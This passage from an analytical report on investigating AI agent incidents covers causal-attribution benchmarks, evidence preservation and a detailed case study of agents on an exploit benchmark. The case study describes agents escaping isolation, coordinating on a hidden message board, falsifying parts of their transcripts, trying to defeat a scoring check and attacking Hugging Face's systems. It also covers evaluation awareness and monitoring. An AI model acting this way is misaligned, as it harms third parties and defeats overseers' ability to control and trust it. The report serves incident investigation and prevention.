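| A and B both needed | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| B or C enough | {B}, {C} | {B, C} |
| A needed with B or C | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A}, {B, C} |
| Any two of A, B and C | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Exemption cancels a rule | the empty set | {exemption} |

The designers would have to confirm each pattern by re-running the agent, because a model may not respond to the planted events as intended. With three events and 100 runs for each of the eight combinations, this takes 800 runs per record, or 160,000 for 200 records. To avoid circular analysis, they should measure the final rates on new runs, not the ones used to choose the records. They should also replay the unedited record, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend, to check whether replaying alone changes the agent's behaviour. ReplayRCA includes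 a similar control, which *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes as a placebo that keeps the original action.

Each planted text should also appear in records where it has no effect because its partner is missing, so that a classifier that reads one event at a time can't tell whether the text belongs to a combination. The records should vary in length and in the distance between planted events. According to *ReCast* (2026), the multi-agent runs in TraceElephant average 25 candidate steps, with a maximum of 59, far fewer than in a long coding session.

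A method should get full credit only for returning the correct sets. Partial credit can be misleading, as Xu and Gao found on Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0 per cent. But it named exactly the right agents in only 1.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. A second test could measure how well methods predict how often the agent would take the harmful action after deleting one or two particular events, which an operator needs to know before choosing a remedy.

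Good results on planted combinations might not carry over to real incidents. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao's classifier found 66 per cent of artificial errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the artificial errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. The benchmark of planted combinations should therefore include some natural incidents, with answers from the same kind of experiments. The designers wouldn't know which events to vary in these incidents, so they could confirm the combinations they found but couldn't be sure they had found them all.

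## What these methods can add to the investigation of an incident

Investigators of a real incident have no annotated answer to compare with a method's scores. They have to decide what to save before they know which events matter, and they may lose access to the model or its tools before they can test anything. How much the methods can add therefore depends largely on which evidence survives.

### What an investigator needs

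Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt ideas from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are developers' choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software around the model.
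- Contextual factors belong to a particular run, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They come closest to the harm and result from the other two groups.

In the support-agent example, the false memory note is a contextual factor and the agent's trust in it is a cognitive error. The standing instruction is a system factor if the developer put it in the system prompt. An investigator can delete the note or the instruction, but can't test the effect of training by deleting events, because every edited history is run through the same trained model.

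Training changes can also combine. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have tipped the model towards flattery. Editing conversations with the updated model couldn't have separated the effects of these changes, because all of them were present in every conversation.

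Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Each can reveal something the others miss. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the software around it passed on only some of the error messages. The log of what the model read would look complete, and an investigator would need the terminal's output to notice the missing messages. Ezell and colleagues also want developers and deployers to retain this information for investigators. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning, because reporting to them is voluntary.

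Besides a readable log, an investigator testing a combination of events needs the exact input to the model at each call (including any summary of earlier steps), the model version, its settings and the state of its tools.

Reporting rules have been less specific than this. In 2025, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for developers to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and carry out a "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not yet described how to do this analysis or what information to use. A timeline and a plausible explanation might have satisfied that wording, but they wouldn't show whether two events were both necessary or either alone would have been enough.

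### Three conditions behind the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

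OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one of its report's three investigators came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal software repository as an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

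OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of three conditions. It inferred all three from run data and transcripts, and reports no re-run with any of them changed.

| Condition | Main evidence | Tested by re-running? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved | no |
| Persistence over long runs | Agents with more reasoning effort used the board more often | no, though OpenAI compared runs with different budgets |
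| Messages between agents | The agents' written reasoning, and how quickly they joined the attack | no |

The first association is very strong, since OpenAI's percentages imply that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. But agents probably also work longer on tasks they can't solve, so persistence may explain some of the difference. OpenAI could separate the effects of failure and persistence by comparing solved and unsolved tasks at the same reasoning budget. This would also give a first estimate of how the two interact, without any new runs.

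The timing suggests that messages between agents may have contributed to the attack. METR found that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent on 11 July, after one agent reported a way in. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It gave two of OpenAI's conditions as joint reasons. This agent gave its reasons beforehand, so they could influence what it did next, whereas the PocketOS agent explained itself only after the deletion. But to find out whether the agent needed both reasons, an investigator would have to remove each one and let the agent continue.

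The three conditions also weren't independent. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for help. If the tasks had been solvable, agents might never have written many of the messages. Deleting the messages from a transcript would show whether an agent needed them to act as it did once they were there, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if the tasks had been solvable.

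Messages may have mattered more for the scale of the attack than for the first attempts to leave the test environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. A persistent model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage, and the account mentions no help from other agents. One case with a different setup is weak evidence, but it suggests that an impossible task and a persistent model can be enough to lead to an attempt.

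OpenAI ran one relevant experiment after the incident. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt used in OpenAI's products. This result is useful for prevention, but the experiment tested a safeguard, not the three conditions. OpenAI also changed the software and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

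An experiment on the three conditions would need eight versions, combining solvable or unsolvable tasks, short or long budgets, and a board with or without messages. Matched tasks may be feasible, since METR found that the agents had built solvable versions of many of the unsolvable ones. With 100 runs per version, the investigator could estimate each version's rate to within about 10 percentage points, but the estimate of the three-way interaction could be off by up to about 28 points in either direction.

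### A possible fourth condition

METR's findings point to another condition missing from OpenAI's list. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these answers. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. They kept looking for ways to defeat this check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

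OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to obtain solutions. METR thinks learning about the scoring system was the more important motive. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, a language model classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scoring system to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications carefully.

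The two explanations predict different results in a re-run. If the mistaken belief was necessary, agents who knew how the scoring really worked would still have cheated, but they would have submitted the answers they had and left Hugging Face alone. If they mainly wanted solutions, the correct information would have made less difference.

Scoring events one at a time could easily overlook this belief. The paper came early in the agents' work, so incremental scoring might assign it little credit. Messages on the board repeated its content, so deleting only the paper might not change the outcome. An investigator should therefore change every statement of the belief together.

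The messages were also partly redundant. Agents had started a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and several agents made the same discoveries independently. Deleting the first message on the main board probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. A set of changes that prevented it would more likely include closing the channel or correcting a belief that hundreds of agents shared.

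### Limits of the investigation

The METR team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The team could not query the research model and does not report re-running the incident.

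Access to more records changed the findings. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, METR had about 1,300 transcripts. It checked this set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for their authors, and it could attribute 99 of them to an agent in the set. METR learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

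At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that did not match what the computer had done. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. According to METR, the technique didn't let agents see any output that was missing from the transcript. Such a transcript can still show what the model had read before a decision, so re-scoring that decision may be valid. It is much less reliable as a record of what the agent did to the outside world.

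Other records had gaps. When an agent's container (its working environment) reset, the transcript lost recent entries and the agent returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent then read messages it could not remember sending. An event missing from an agent's transcript can therefore influence the agent again through its surroundings.

The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The model overlooked data and invented differences between datasets. It also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the model did not clearly identify this as deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by the model but could not rule them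 out, and copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. Using a model from another developer and planting cases with known answers would help investigators estimate such errors.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised the investigation's narrow scope, its use of a model involved in the incident and its lack of access to the main model. One argued that the investigation was not truly independent because OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite METR back. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. METR writes that, except where it says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

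METR had called for much broader access before its report appeared. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. It expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without access to the models, outsiders can study what the agents wrote but can't test what would have changed their actions.

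### Whether a re-run recreates the incident

The original model may be unavailable even to its developer. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and moved its weights to restricted storage. METR learned that even OpenAI's own researchers could not query it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented controlled tests. Because OpenAI kept the weights, such tests could still be run later if it allows them in a secure environment.

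GPT-5.6 Sol could serve as a substitute because some of its copies joined the attack. But results from Sol would mainly support conclusions about Sol, since the same combination of events can affect two models differently.

Nobody can restore the outside world exactly. Hugging Face has since revoked the agents' access, and a re-run must not attack its real systems again. A simulated version would have to answer requests that no agent made in July. The times of individual actions are also uncertain because METR had to reconstruct them. The median error in its main check was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of hours could put a message after a decision it had influenced.

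Re-running every agent would create new messages and a different sequence of events. It is more practical to re-run one agent and keep the others' messages as recorded. This tests that agent's decision, but not how the other agents would have reacted to a change.

An investigator can check a reconstruction by re-running it unedited. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. The investigator could restore a random sample of these agents to the point just before they joined or declined. If only 40 per cent joined in the re-run, the reconstruction would be missing something important. The sample has to be drawn from agents that declined as well as those that joined, because a sample of only those that joined would probably show a lower rate even in a perfect reconstruction.

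Models may also recognise that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Excluding re-runs in which the model mentions a test would therefore leave most of the affected runs in the data.

In a re-run of the Hugging Face incident, the agents' suspicion that they are being tested is not necessarily a flaw, since the original agents knew that something would score their work. The re-run mainly has to preserve the belief that the outside systems were real. Suspicion is a more serious problem for the PocketOS deletion, which happened during ordinary work. A partial check is to run every version both with and without an explicit statement that the situation is a test. If the events under investigation have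 similar effects either way, suspicion of a test is less likely to explain the result.

### A feasible order of work

These difficulties are a reason to investigate in stages, each of which supports a different claim. Methods that need little compute first narrow the list of candidate events, and re-runs, which need much more, then test only the most important ones.

| Stage | Work | Claim it can support |
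|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Save the model, its inputs, the tools' state and independent records | What happened and in what order, as far as the records are complete |
| Screen | Re-score the action with single events and groups removed | These events deserve a closer test |
| Search | Re-score combinations of the remaining events | These events interact in edited records, on a stated scale |
| Confirm | Re-run the most important combinations | Changing these events changes how often this model acts harmfully in the restored setting |
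| Report | Compare rival explanations and list what remains untested | Which explanations fit the evidence, and which tests could separate them |

Responders should contain the danger immediately, but where it is safe, they should copy the affected systems before revoking credentials, rebuilding machines or shutting models down, because each of these steps can destroy something a re-run needs. Investigators should then compare the agent's log with records the agent could not alter. In the Hugging Face incident, these include the victim's own logs, which The Decoder says contained about 17,600 automated actions.

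During screening, an investigator should remove groups of events with similar content as well as single events, to avoid missing redundant events such as the memory note and the tool result. A low score should not rule out an event that supplies permission, a motive or a belief about the rules. Single-event methods often rank the wrong event first, even in benchmarks, so the shortlist should include more events than the investigator's preferred explanation needs.

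If ten events remain, re-scoring all their combinations takes 1,024 readings, so the investigator doesn't need a sampling method such as ProxySPEX. Re-running each combination 100 times would take 102,400 runs, so it makes sense to use re-scoring to choose up to five events and re-run only their combinations. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the investigator has to shorten the list another way, such as by doing a few re-runs with whole groups of events removed.

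The investigator should choose the main comparisons before seeing the confirmation runs, and should state where each re-run begins. For the support agent, a good report would list the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal preventing sets. It would also list any other source that might still confirm the address, such as the partner directory, and include whether the agent could consult it during the re-runs.

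The investigator's conclusion should claim only what the last completed stage supports. After screening, the investigator can say that the memory note may have contributed. After re-scoring combinations, they can say that the note and the tool result look redundant in the recorded history. Only re-runs support the claim that correcting both would have prevented the leak, and only for the tested model and setting. By this standard, OpenAI's three conditions are still only candidates, though well supported, because no experiment has yet shown that all three were necessary.

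### Causes outside the trajectory

Some of the best remedies may involve conditions that were the same in every edited history. In the example, the support agent could email a customer table to an outside address without approval. That permission gets no score because it is present in all eight rows of the example's table, although withdrawing it would prevent every leak. To test a permission, the investigator has to change the agent's configuration, not just its record.

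The trajectory also leaves out some of the human oversight. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the repository as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI paused cyber tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the intrusion began. Attribution methods can't score the decision to continue because it isn't in any agent's record. Investigators have to use interviews, alerts and internal messages instead.

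Investigators can test an automatic monitor by running it on the saved transcripts. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though someone would still have had to stop the agents in time. Investigators should also run the monitor on ordinary transcripts to measure how often it raises false alarms, because staff may ignore a system that raises too many.

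Training is the hardest of these causes to test. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. Serious unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI suspects that agents generalised from training in which they used an approved tool for working together. But other developers' models have shown similar behaviour. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

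An agent's persistence depends partly on the conditions of the run, such as its budget, and partly on the model's training. An investigator can re-run the agent with a smaller budget, but the model's trained tendency to keep trying stays the same. Testing that tendency would require training another version without the suspected tasks or rewards, as METR proposes. Comparing the research model with GPT-5.6 Sol would be easier, but the two differ in more than their persistence, so a difference in behaviour wouldn't show which part of training caused it.
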